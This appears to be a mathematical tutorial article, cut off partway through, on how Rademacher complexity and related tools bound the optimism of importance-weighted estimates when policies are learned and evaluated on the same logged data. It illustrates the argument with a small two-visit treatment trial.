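# Rademacher complexity bounds for estimating the value of learned sequential decision policies from logged data

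## Why does a policy look better on the data it was learned from?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made by a different rule. It is most useful when decisions come in sequence and testing a new rule live would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Analysts often search a set of records for the rule that appears best, then use the same records to estimate how well that rule performs. This estimate is too high on average. Rademacher complexity bounds, from statistical learning theory, limit the error for every rule under consideration at once. The limit is tighter when those rules, as a group, are less able to match random noise.

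Several fields need such estimates. In medicine, *Stage-Aware Learning for Dynamic Treatments* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that adapt each stage of a patient's treatment to the response so far, with chronic disease and COVID-19 in mind. In social policy, several countries have used algorithms to match thousands of refugees to cities, according to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026). Firms with recommender systems try candidate rules on old data before any live test, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes. The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, wherever people are part of the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as cases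 where nobody can build an accurate simulator and early mistakes do real harm. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from a 23-session pilot to evaluate alternative rules for a health coach built on a language model, but it judged them only one turn at a time and did not claim an unbiased estimate of their long-run value.

### A trial with two decisions

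Ye and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small invented trial in which each patient receives treatment A or B at each of two visits. At the first visit, the trial assigns A or B with probability 0.5 each. At the second, it repeats the patient's first treatment with probability 0.3 and switches to the other with probability 0.7. Rewards measure clinical benefit, and patients who receive the same sequence of treatments have the same total reward.

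A trajectory is the full record of one patient, stage by stage: what the doctors observed, which treatments they gave and what rewards followed. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, which is 2 in the trial. The logged data are n trajectories, and the logging policy, μ, is the rule that chose the actions in them, in this case the trial's randomisation scheme. A policy is any rule that maps the history so far to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. The policy class, Π, is the set of policies the learner chooses from. A class often has parameters, as in Peshkin and Shelton's *Learning from Scarce Experience*, where each setting of the parameters is one policy and the class contains all of them. For each patient, the trial records only treatments and rewards, so its deterministic policies reduce to four, one for each sequence of treatments.

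The value of a policy, V(π), is the expected total reward when that policy makes every decision. If rewards are fixed, the value of "always give A then A" is the reward for that sequence.

| Sequence | Probability under the logging policy | Total reward (= value) | Added to the estimate by each matching patient, n = 20 | Standard deviation of the estimate, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.15 | 25 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
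| AB | 0.35 | 15 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| BA | 0.35 | 23 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| BB | 0.15 | 13 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

The best sequence is also one of the two rarest. This is common in medicine, where the best treatment may be new, scarce or unpleasant.

### The importance-weighted estimate

An analyst who has only the logged data must estimate V(π) from patients whom μ treated. The standard device is to reweight them, and Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought it to reinforcement learning. Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward, aₜ for the action at stage t and hₜ for the history before that action. The probability of τ under a policy π splits into two factors:

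P_π(τ) = q(τ) × π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(a_T | h_T)

The factor q(τ) collects everything the environment contributes: the probability of each observation and each reward, given what came before. Nobody knows q. But q does not depend on who chooses the actions, so the same q(τ) appears in P_μ(τ), the probability of the trajectory under the logging policy. When one divides the first by the second, q cancels and leaves the importance weight:

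w_π(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) = [π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(a_T | h_T)] / [μ(a₁ | h₁) × … × μ(a_T | h_T)]

Every term on the right is a probability of an action, which the analyst can compute from the two policies. Peshkin and Shelton make this cancellation the basis of their method, because it lets one policy's data serve to estimate the value of another without any model of the environment. The estimate is the weighted average

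V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ w_π(τᵢ) R(τᵢ)

For a policy fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased: its average over all the datasets that μ might have produced equals V(π). It is enough to check one trajectory, since V̂(π) is an average of n terms with the same distribution. Under the logging policy, the expected value of w_π(τ) R(τ) is

Σ_τ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) R(τ) = V(π)

The step needs P_μ(τ) to be positive wherever P_π(τ) is. Otherwise, the sum on the left omits trajectories that the sum on the right contains, and no weighting can recover the reward of an action that the logging policy never took. Overlap is the stronger condition that μ gives some minimum probability to every action the policies in Π might take. Unbiasedness needs only a positive probability, but the minimum keeps the weights bounded. In the trial, the minimum at any one stage is 0.3.

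Randomisation satisfies two further conditions that may fail in observational records. The recorded history must contain whatever influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the analyst must know the logging probabilities or estimate them well. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that offer help unprompted, lists much the same conditions for evaluating such systems from logs.

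### What twenty patients give

With n = 20 and the policy AA, a patient who received AA has weight 1/0.15, or 6.7, and every other patient has weight zero. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, points out that under any deterministic policy the weight is either zero or the inverse of the logging probability, with no intermediate values to smooth the average. Each AA patient therefore adds 25/(0.15 × 20) = 8.3 to the estimate. On average three of the twenty patients receive AA, which gives the correct value of 25. If five do, the estimate is 41.7, although no patient can have a reward above 25. In about 4% of datasets (0.85²⁰) no patient receives AA, and the estimate for AA, the best policy in the class, is zero.

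The standard deviations in the table follow from the same arithmetic. If a sequence has logging probability p and reward R, each patient contributes R/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so the estimate from n patients has standard deviation R × √((1 − p)/(np)). For AA that is 13.3, more than half the value being estimated. Only 15% of the patients provide any information about AA in this calculation, and the share falls further as the number of decisions rises. Ye and colleagues call this problem the curse of full-matching.

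The method can do better in this trial if we divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. The estimate is then exactly 25 whenever at least one patient had AA, because every AA patient has the same reward. This self-normalised estimate usually has lower variance than the plain average, but it has some bias. The theory usually starts from the plain average because it is a sum of independent terms, each with the right mean, so the standard inequalities of probability apply to it directly.

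### Choosing the highest estimate

Let π̂ be the policy in Π with the highest estimate. Each V̂(π) is unbiased taken alone, yet V̂(π̂) is not an unbiased estimate of V(π̂). To see why, fix any policy π₀ in the class. In every dataset the highest estimate is at least as large as V̂(π₀), so its average over datasets is at least V(π₀). This holds for every choice of π₀, including the best policy in the class, π★. Therefore

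E[V̂(π̂)] ≥ V(π★) ≥ E[V(π̂)]

where E is the average over datasets. The winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the value of the best policy available, which in turn is at least as high as the value of the policy that won. The first inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses it to show the same bias for optimised decisions in general.

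In the trial, the effect is large even when Π contains only two policies, AA and BA, with true values 25 and 23. Over all possible datasets of 20 patients, the higher of the two estimates averages 30.7. BA has the higher estimate in 46% of datasets, so the true value of the winner averages 24.1. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by 6.7 on average, even though each policy's estimate is unbiased. The higher estimate exceeds 25, the largest reward any patient can have, in about 66% of datasets, while the AA estimate alone does so in 35%. Adding AB and BB to Π can raise the highest estimate but never lower it.

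Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove the inequality another way, using a device that the later theory also relies on. They introduce a ghost sample, a second dataset that is independent of the first and has the same distribution. The policy π̂ is learned on the first dataset, so it is independent of the ghost sample, and its estimated value there is unbiased for V(π̂). The highest score any policy gets on the ghost sample is at least as high as π̂'s, so on average it is at least V(π̂). Because the two datasets have the same distribution, the same is true of the highest score on the first dataset. The average top score equals the average of V(π̂) only if the policy that scores highest on one dataset also scores highest on every other.

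Ying and colleagues also show that the bias can be arbitrarily large. Their construction has a single decision, a uniform logging policy and many actions, a small fraction of which have reward 1 and the rest 0. The class contains every policy. Suppose there are a million actions, one in a thousand of which is rewarded, and 20 logged decisions. About 2% of datasets contain a rewarded action. In those, the learner puts all its probability on the rewarded actions it has seen, and the estimate is about 50,000. Averaged over all datasets, the estimate is about 990, while the learned policy's true value is about 0.02. No policy can have a value above 1. The example is deliberately extreme, and no sensible analyst would trust weights that reach a million.

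Experiments show milder versions of the problem. In the same paper, the researchers trained policies on small grid-navigation tasks by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters step by step to raise its estimated value. With 30 logged trajectories, the estimate exceeded the true value by 57% on a 5×5 grid, 204% on an 8×8 grid and about 1,900% on a 16×16 grid. With 50 trajectories, the excess was 44% on the 5×5 grid and 201% on the 8×8 grid. Self-normalised weights reduced the excess, but it was still 150% on the 8×8 grid with 30 trajectories. Li's benchmark involves a single decision, whom to treat under a fixed budget, and caps every weight at 50. Even there, the estimated value was too high when a rule was fitted and evaluated on the same data. Evaluating the learning procedure on data it had not used reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings with known treatment effects.

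Replacing the weights with a fitted model of outcomes does not remove the optimism. Bastani and her co-authors built a simulated refugee-matching problem in which no assignment could beat a random one, and the usual model-based evaluation still estimated employment gains of around 60%. They found 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains from learned policies, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. The optimism comes partly from systematic errors in the fitted model, because learning favors actions that these errors make look better than they are. The errors can remain even if the analyst fits separate models on separate halves of the data. Importance weighting with known logging probabilities has no such errors, and its optimism comes entirely from using the same data to learn and evaluate the policy. Holding out some trajectories and using only those to estimate the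 learned policy's value removes this optimism, but leaves fewer trajectories for learning. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) treats holding out data as standard practice.

### Regret and the worst-case deviation

A guarantee for one fixed policy therefore does not cover a learned one. Suppose a method produces, for any policy named in advance, an interval that misses the true value in 5% of datasets. For 100 policies with independent errors, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose values have been overestimated. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) addresses this gap, since most earlier work had dealt with a fixed policy.

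Their answer is to control all the errors together. The worst-case deviation is the largest gap between estimated and true value over the whole class:

Δ = sup over π in Π of |V̂(π) − V(π)|

Here "sup" means the maximum, or the least upper bound if an infinite class has no maximum. If Δ shrinks to zero as the number of trajectories grows, the estimates converge uniformly. Any policy in the class satisfies V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − Δ, even one that a heuristic chose after looking at the data.

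A bound on Δ also says how good the learned policy is compared with the best one available. The regret of π̂ is V(π★) − V(π̂), the value lost by choosing π̂ instead of π★. Add and subtract the two estimates:

V(π★) − V(π̂) = [V(π★) − V̂(π★)] + [V̂(π★) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest estimate in the class. Each of the outer brackets is at most Δ, so the regret is at most 2Δ. The factor of two arises because the best policy's value can be underestimated while the chosen policy's value is overestimated. No smaller factor would do in general, since both errors can reach Δ in the same dataset. If the search over Π returns a policy whose estimate is ε below the maximum, the same argument gives a regret of at most 2Δ + ε. Jiang and Xie stress the parallel with ordinary classification, where the same kind of argument shows that the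 classifier with the fewest errors on the training data will do nearly as well on new cases.

The inequality can be very loose. Suppose that of the twenty patients, one received AA, eight AB, eight BA and three BB, and that the estimates are 8.3, 17.1, 26.3 and 13.0. The learner picks BA, whose true value is 23, so the regret is 2. The worst-case deviation Δ is 16.7, from the estimate for AA, so the bound 2Δ is 33.3. No two policies in the trial differ in value by more than 12, so the inequality gives no information in this dataset. With 2,000 patients, the standard deviation of the AA estimate falls from 13.3 to 1.3, and the bound begins to separate good policies from bad ones. The analyst cannot compute Δ in either case, because it depends on the true values, but can use the logged data to find an upper limit on Δ that holds with high probability.

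## How can one dataset bound the error for every policy at once?

A bound on the worst-case deviation must hold whichever policy turns out to have the largest error. The standard four-step proof is not specific to sequential decisions, and it applies once policy evaluation is written as an average.

Give each policy π a function of a single trajectory, the importance weight times the total reward:

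g_π(τ) = w_π(τ) R(τ)

The estimated value is then the sample mean of this function, and the true value is its expectation under the logging policy:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ g_π(τᵢ)  and  V(π) = E[g_π(τ)]

Choosing a policy now means choosing a function, and the number of decisions matters only through its effect on the values g_π can take. The proof assumes the n trajectories are independent draws from one distribution and every g_π lies between 0 and some number B. In the trial with two visits, B is 25/0.15 = 166.7, the amount an AA patient contributes to the sum for the policy AA. If rewards can be negative, B is the width of an interval containing all values of g_π.

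The argument below bounds the largest overestimate, sup over π of [V̂(π) − V(π)], because a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value may choose one whose value is overestimated. Swapping V̂ and V throughout gives the same bound for the largest underestimate.

### Step 1: replace the true value with a ghost sample

The proof uses a ghost sample of n trajectories, so called, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, because nobody needs to draw it in practice. Write τ′₁, …, τ′ₙ for its trajectories and V̂′(π) for the estimate from them. The ghost estimate of any fixed policy averages out to the true value, so V(π) = E′[V̂′(π)], where E′ averages over ghost samples only. For each policy,

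V̂(π) − V(π) = E′[V̂(π) − V̂′(π)]

The next move takes the expectation outside the supremum. One policy that has to do well against the average of all ghost samples cannot beat a policy chosen afresh for each of them. In symbols, this is Jensen's inequality, which applies because a supremum is a convex function:

sup_π E′[V̂(π) − V̂′(π)] ≤ E′ sup_π [V̂(π) − V̂′(π)]

Averaging over the real data as well gives

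E sup_π [V̂(π) − V(π)] ≤ E sup_π [V̂(π) − V̂′(π)]

The right-hand side now depends only on 2n trajectories and no longer contains V(π), which depends on an unknown distribution. A deterministic policy either matches a trajectory or gives it weight zero, so even an infinite policy class can produce at most 2²ⁿ different patterns of matches on those trajectories.

### Step 2: swap real and ghost trajectories at random

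Each real trajectory τᵢ is paired with a ghost trajectory τ′ᵢ. The two are independent and have the same distribution, so a real AA patient paired with a ghost BA patient is as likely as the reverse. Swapping the trajectories in any pair therefore leaves the distribution of all the data unchanged, but it reverses the sign of g_π(τᵢ) − g_π(τ′ᵢ) for every policy π at once.

Since any pattern of exchanges leaves the average supremum where it was, one can toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to exchange it. Let σᵢ be +1 or −1 with probability ½ each, independently of everything else. Then

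E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ [g_π(τᵢ) − g_π(τ′ᵢ)] = E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [g_π(τᵢ) − g_π(τ′ᵢ)]

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the signs randomise which point of each pair belongs to which sample. This step is an exact equality, and probabilists call the whole technique symmetrisation.

### Step 3: separate the two samples

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Splitting the real part from the ghost part gives

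E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [g_π(τᵢ) − g_π(τ′ᵢ)] ≤ E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g_π(τᵢ) + E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) g_π(τ′ᵢ)

The two terms on the right are equal. The ghost trajectories have the same distribution as the real ones, and a fair coin with its sides relabelled is still a fair coin. Each term is the Rademacher average of the class:

Radₙ(Π) = E sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g_π(τᵢ)

where E averages over both the trajectories and the signs. The first three steps together give

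E sup_π [V̂(π) − V(π)] ≤ 2 Radₙ(Π)

The ghost sample has now disappeared. What remains involves n trajectories from the logging policy and n coin tosses.

### What the average measures

To define the Rademacher average, we toss a coin for each logged trajectory. A policy scores well if its weighted rewards are larger on the trajectories that came up heads than on those that came up tails. The coins are independent of the data, so a good score reflects only luck and the freedom to choose among policies. The Rademacher average is the best score in the class, averaged over all tosses and datasets. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), which studies rules for a single treatment decision, describes its version as a measure of how much a class can overfit to random coin flips.

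A class with one policy has a Rademacher average of exactly zero, because the policy's score averages zero over the coin tosses and there is no other policy to choose. At the other extreme, a class may be so rich that, for any assignment of values between 0 and B to the trajectories, some policy produces those values. Then for each set of tosses, some policy has the value B on heads and 0 on tails. Half the tosses are heads on average, so the Rademacher average is B/2 and the bound is B. This bound is uninformative, because the estimate and the true value both lie between 0 and B and so can never differ by more than B.

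The trial falls in between. In the dataset of twenty patients, with one AA, eight AB, eight BA and three BB, the score of the policy AA is +8.3 or −8.3, depending on one patient's coin. The score of BA adds 3.3 for each head among its eight patients and subtracts 3.3 for each tail. The highest of the four policies' scores, averaged over every possible outcome of the coins, is 8.2, and twice that is 16.5. The worst-case deviation in this dataset was 16.7, from underestimating AA. A single dataset can exceed the bound in Step 3 because that bound applies to the average over datasets.

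### Step 4: from the average dataset to the one in hand

An analyst has only one dataset, which may be unluckier than average. McDiarmid's inequality limits how unlucky it can be. The inequality concerns any quantity f computed from n independent inputs, where changing input i alone moves f by at most cᵢ. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, state it in the form

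P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ²)

Here f is the largest overestimate, and the inputs are the trajectories. Replace one trajectory τⱼ with any other trajectory τ*, and leave the rest alone. The true values stay put, and for each policy the estimate moves by

(1/n) × |g_π(τⱼ) − g_π(τ*)| ≤ B/n

because both values of g_π lie between 0 and B. If every member of a collection of numbers moves by at most B/n, their supremum does too. So cᵢ = B/n for every i. The trial reaches this limit: replacing an AB patient with an AA patient among twenty raises the estimate for AA by 8.3, which is 166.7/20.

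The sum of the squares is n × (B/n)² = B²/n, and the probability of exceeding the mean by t is at most exp(−2nt²/B²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for t gives t = B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Combined with Step 3, this proves the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

V̂(π) − V(π) ≤ 2 Radₙ(Π) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove this by the same steps for functions with values between 0 and 1, and dividing g_π by B brings it into that range. For a single policy the first term is zero, which leaves Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for the mean of bounded observations. Searching a class of policies therefore adds 2 Radₙ(Π) to the bound, with no separate term for the number of policies.

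To bound overestimates and underestimates together, apply the theorem in each direction with failure probability δ/2. The only change is that ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ).

### The version an analyst can compute

Radₙ(Π) still averages over datasets that the analyst never sees. The empirical Rademacher average fixes the logged data S and averages over the coins alone:

Rad_S(Π) = E_σ sup_π (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g_π(τᵢ)

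The 8.2 calculated above is an example. Changing one trajectory moves Rad_S(Π) by at most B/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is also close to its mean, Radₙ(Π), with high probability. Bandeira and colleagues give the resulting bound with a factor of 3 on the deviation term and ln(2/δ) inside the root, because the usual derivation applies the inequality twice. Applying it once, to the largest overestimate minus 2 Rad_S(Π), is enough. This difference has a mean of at most zero, by Step 3, and changing one trajectory moves it by at most B/n + 2B/n = 3B/n. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* treats the two quantities jointly in this way and credits the better constants to Don Hush and Clint Scovel.

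The four versions are as follows, with the size of the deviation term in the trial for 2,000 patients and δ = 0.05.

| Quantity bounded, for all policies at once | Complexity term | Deviation term | Deviation term in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate, V̂(π) − V(π) | 2 Radₙ(Π) | B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 4.6 |
| Error in either direction, Δ | 2 Radₙ(Π) | B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 5.1 |
| Overestimate, from the data | 2 Rad_S(Π) | 3B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | 13.7 |
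| Error in either direction, from the data | 2 Rad_S(Π) | 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) | 15.2 |

With 2,000 patients, Radₙ(Π) is about 1.0, so the first row limits every overestimate to about 6.5. With 20 patients, the deviation terms are ten times larger. For the dataset above, the third row gives 16.5 + 136.8 ≈ 153, which is useless because no policy in the trial has a value above 25.

Regret needs less than the two-sided bound. The best policy π★ does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality alone covers the chance that its value is underestimated. Only the chosen policy needs the uniform bound. Giving each of the two events probability δ/2 yields

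V(π★) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Radₙ(Π) + 2B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

In the trial with 2,000 patients, the right-hand side is 12.1, compared with 14.0 from doubling the second row. Neither bound rules out any policy, because the best and worst policies differ by 12. With 20,000 patients, the right-hand side falls to 3.8, so the learner chooses AA or BA with probability at least 95%.

Computing Rad_S(Π) is itself a policy search. For one set of coin tosses, the supremum is the highest score that any policy reaches on the same trajectories after each total reward is multiplied by its toss, +1 or −1. An analyst can run the learning algorithm on these randomly signed rewards, repeat with new tosses and average the results. Koltchinskii makes the corresponding observation for classifiers, where the task becomes training on randomly relabelled examples. A single set of tosses is enough if the factor of 3 in the deviation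 term is raised to 5. The larger factor allows for the extra randomness, because changing a trajectory and its sign together can move the score by 2B/n.

The search has to find the true maximum, because an algorithm that stops at a poor local optimum underestimates the richness of the class and makes the bound too small to trust. Bartlett and Mendelson regard this optimisation as hard for most interesting classes, so the literature mostly relies on hand-derived upper limits on the average.

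### Differences in notation and constants

Definitions of the Rademacher average differ by a factor of two or more, so carrying a constant from one paper to another is risky. Bandeira and colleagues use the definition given here. Koltchinskii puts an absolute value inside the supremum, so a policy also scores well by consistently opposing the coins. Bartlett and Mendelson also use the absolute value, but multiply the sum by 2/n where others use 1/n, so the factor of 2 is missing from their theorem.

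The absolute value can only make the average larger, as the last line of the derivation in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) shows. The increase is substantial for small classes. If Π contains only AA, the average for the twenty patients above is 0 without the absolute value and 8.3 with it. The version with the absolute value bounds errors in both directions and keeps ln(1/δ) in the deviation term. For a class of policies, the version without it is usually the better choice, since switching to ln(2/δ) adds only 0.5 in the trial with 2,000 patients.

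Other constants depend on the range a theorem assumes for the functions. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) checks the two-sided theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. It assumes that the functions lie between −b and b, an interval of width 2b, and its deviation term is b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For functions that are never negative, setting b = B makes this term twice as large as necessary. Bartlett and Mendelson's deviation term for losses between 0 and 1 is √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), four times the sharper version apart from the change in the logarithm. Their term is larger because they first subtract a reference function from every function in the class, which doubles the range, and then apply McDiarmid's inequality again to the function they subtracted.

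Some papers on policy learning state the theorem using the Rademacher average of the policies themselves and account for the size of the rewards in a multiplier. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) has a one-sided bound of this form, 2C × (Rad + (5/2)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))), where Rad is the empirical Rademacher average of the policy class. The constant C grows with the largest possible outcome and the assumed strength of the unrecorded influences on treatment.

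The Lean proof also makes explicit a condition that textbooks often omit. A class with real-valued parameters is uncountable, and the supremum over an uncountable class may not have a well-defined probability distribution. Koltchinskii avoids the problem by assuming countable classes. Sonoda and colleagues allow a continuous range of parameters, as long as a countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others and each function changes continuously with its parameters. Policies whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their parameters meet both conditions. A rule such as "treat if the score exceeds c" fails the second because it jumps as c changes, but restricting c to rational values gives the same supremum.

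### Why the unit is the whole trajectory

In all these formulas, n is the number of trajectories, so twenty patients with two visits each give n = 20. The proof does not hold with n = 40, the number of visits.

Step 2 relies on exchanges that leave the distribution unchanged. Suppose one patient received AA and another BB. Exchanging only their second treatments gives one AB patient and one BA patient. Under the logging policy, the original pair has probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, while the new pair has probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, more than five times as much. The second treatment depends on the first, so one cannot move it between patients as if it were a separate observation. In most medical records this dependence is stronger, because doctors also respond to how the patient did after the first visit. For this reason, Ye and colleagues define the history at each stage to include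 all earlier treatments and measurements. Step 4 also fails, because McDiarmid's inequality requires independent inputs.

Treating each trajectory as one sample removes the difficulty, because the proof allows any dependence within a trajectory. This also works without importance weights. *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping* (2022) bounds the value of rules that decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. One can calculate the expected reward of any such rule directly on each recorded path, so the path corresponds to τ and the expected reward to g_π.

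The drawback is that longer trajectories do not increase n, while each additional decision can multiply the largest weight, raising B. The proof as it stands fails if trajectories depend on one another, for instance when one patient's outcome influences the next patient's treatment.

### Where the argument came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the first general theorem on uniform convergence in 1971. Their proof also compared the data with a second sample and exchanged entries between the two, then counted the patterns that a class of events can form on 2n points. According to Koltchinskii, random signs were already familiar in other parts of analysis and probability. His own work in 1981, Pollard's in 1982 and above all Giné and Zinn's in 1984 brought them into the study of uniform convergence, where they made the original proofs much simpler.

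For a long time, random signs were used only in proofs. Counting patterns gives a bound that holds for every data distribution but is often much too loose for the one at hand. In 2001, Koltchinskii proposed calculating how well a class fits random signs on the actual data and using the result as a penalty when choosing between larger and smaller classes. The following year, Bartlett and Mendelson extended the theory to general losses and showed that the new bounds are never much worse than those of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis type and can be considerably better.

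The distribution of logged data depends in part on the logging policy. If the doctors in the trial had assigned each sequence with probability 0.25, B for the same four policies would have been 100 instead of 166.7, and every deviation term in the table would have been 40% smaller.

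## How is the richness of a class of policies measured?

The deviation term of the bound depends only on n, B and δ, but the complexity term, 2 Radₙ(Π), requires the Rademacher average. The trial has only four treatment sequences, so an analyst can compute the average by working through every outcome of the coin flips. A class such as "treat if the blood test exceeds c" contains infinitely many policies, one for each c. For such classes, the standard tools replace the average with an upper bound based on how many policies behave differently on the logged data.

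### Massart's lemma

Once the data are in hand, each policy amounts to a list of n numbers, g_π(τ₁), …, g_π(τₙ). Two policies with the same list score the same whatever the coins show. Let N be the number of different lists, and let r be the largest root mean square of any list, √((1/n) Σᵢ g_π(τᵢ)²). Massart's lemma gives

Rad_S(Π) ≤ r √(2 ln N / n)

The proof turns a maximum into a sum. Write v for a list and λ for any positive number. Jensen's inequality, followed by the fact that the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, gives

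exp(λ E max_v Σᵢ σᵢvᵢ) ≤ E max_v exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢvᵢ) ≤ Σ_v E exp(λ Σᵢ σᵢvᵢ)

The coins are independent, so each expectation on the right is a product of n factors. Each factor is (e^(λvᵢ) + e^(−λvᵢ))/2, which is at most exp(λ²vᵢ²/2). The whole sum is therefore at most N exp(λ²nr²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves

E max_v Σᵢ σᵢvᵢ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λnr²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N/n)/r, where it equals r√(2n ln N). Dividing by n gives the lemma. If the Rademacher average has an absolute value inside the supremum, 2N replaces N, as in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (2025), because the supremum then also covers the negative of each list.

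For the twenty patients in the earlier example, the policy BA has the largest root mean square, 41.6. With N = 4, the lemma gives a bound of 15.5, while the exact average is 8.2. The bound is loose here because the lemma treats all four scores as if they varied as much as the most variable one. Squaring the number of policies raises the bound by only 41%, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

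### Counting patterns in an infinite class

For a single decision between two actions, the match indicator is 1 if the policy chooses the logged action and 0 otherwise. Even an infinite class of deterministic policies produces at most 2ⁿ patterns of matches on n logged histories. For example, the rule "treat if the blood test exceeds c" gives a different policy for each value of c. On twenty patients with different test results, the pattern changes only when c passes a patient's result, so this class produces 21 of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns.

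The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures the flexibility of such a class as the largest number of histories on which it can produce every possible assignment of the two actions. The threshold rule has d = 1 because it can treat or not treat any one patient, but of two patients it can never treat only the one with the lower result. A linear rule, which treats if a weighted sum of p variables exceeds a cut-off, has d = p + 1.

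Sauer's lemma turns the dimension into a count. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n ≥ d histories, where e is 2.718. Up to n = d the number of patterns can double with every new history, but after that it grows only like a power of n. Since a match indicator never exceeds 1, Massart's lemma gives

Rad_S ≤ √(2d ln(en/d) / n)

With d = 5 and n = 1,000, at most 5 × 10¹³ of the 10³⁰¹ conceivable patterns can occur, and the bound is 0.25.

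Subtracting ½ from every match indicator halves this bound. The Rademacher average stays the same because the coins average zero, but r falls from 1 to ½. *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, 2017) combines the lemmas of Sauer and Massart for policies with several treatments by counting patterns for each treatment separately. The printed proof omits a factor of 2 inside the square root, but the stated result still holds because subtracting ½ reduces the quantity inside the root by a factor of 4.

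### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension, because requiring the class to produce every possible assignment of actions is too strong. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) defines it as the size of the largest set of histories that meets the following condition. There are two assignments of actions that disagree on every history in the set, and for any subset, some policy in the class follows the first assignment on that subset and the second on the rest of the set. With two actions, the Natarajan dimension equals the VC dimension.

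Gene Li's thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of Sauer's lemma for K actions, in which a class of Natarajan dimension d can produce at most (en(K+1)²/(2d))^d distinct action patterns on n points. At d = 5 and n = 1,000, the resulting bound on the Rademacher average is 0.29 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, so the number of actions matters little once the dimension is fixed. The thesis also quotes bounds on the number of examples needed in classification. To come within ε of the best rule in the class, a learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case, and on the order of (d ln K)/ε² are enough.

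*Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) proves a lower bound on the regret of single-decision policies learned from logged data. The bound depends on the minimum probability that the logging rule gave to any action, summed over all logged decisions. If the policy class's Natarajan dimension exceeds a ninth of this sum, then for any learning method there is a problem on which expected regret stays above a constant. With 1,000 decisions and a minimum probability of 0.3 for each, this happens once the dimension exceeds 33.

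Counting patterns fails for policies that randomise, because they produce probabilities instead of matches. One substitute is the pseudodimension, the VC dimension of the class of yes-or-no questions "is the function's value at this point at most θ?". When the dimension is 5, the general inequality in Gene Li's thesis requires about 490,000 examples to bring every average within 0.1 of its mean with 95% probability. For match indicators, where the pseudodimension equals the VC dimension, the recentred Massart bound and the theorem of the previous section require about 11,500. Both requirements have the same order of growth, and the gap comes almost entirely from constants.

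### Several decisions

A policy for T decisions is a sequence of rules, one for each stage. A trajectory's importance weight is zero unless the policy agrees with the logged action at every stage, so the trajectory's match indicator is the product of the T stage indicators.

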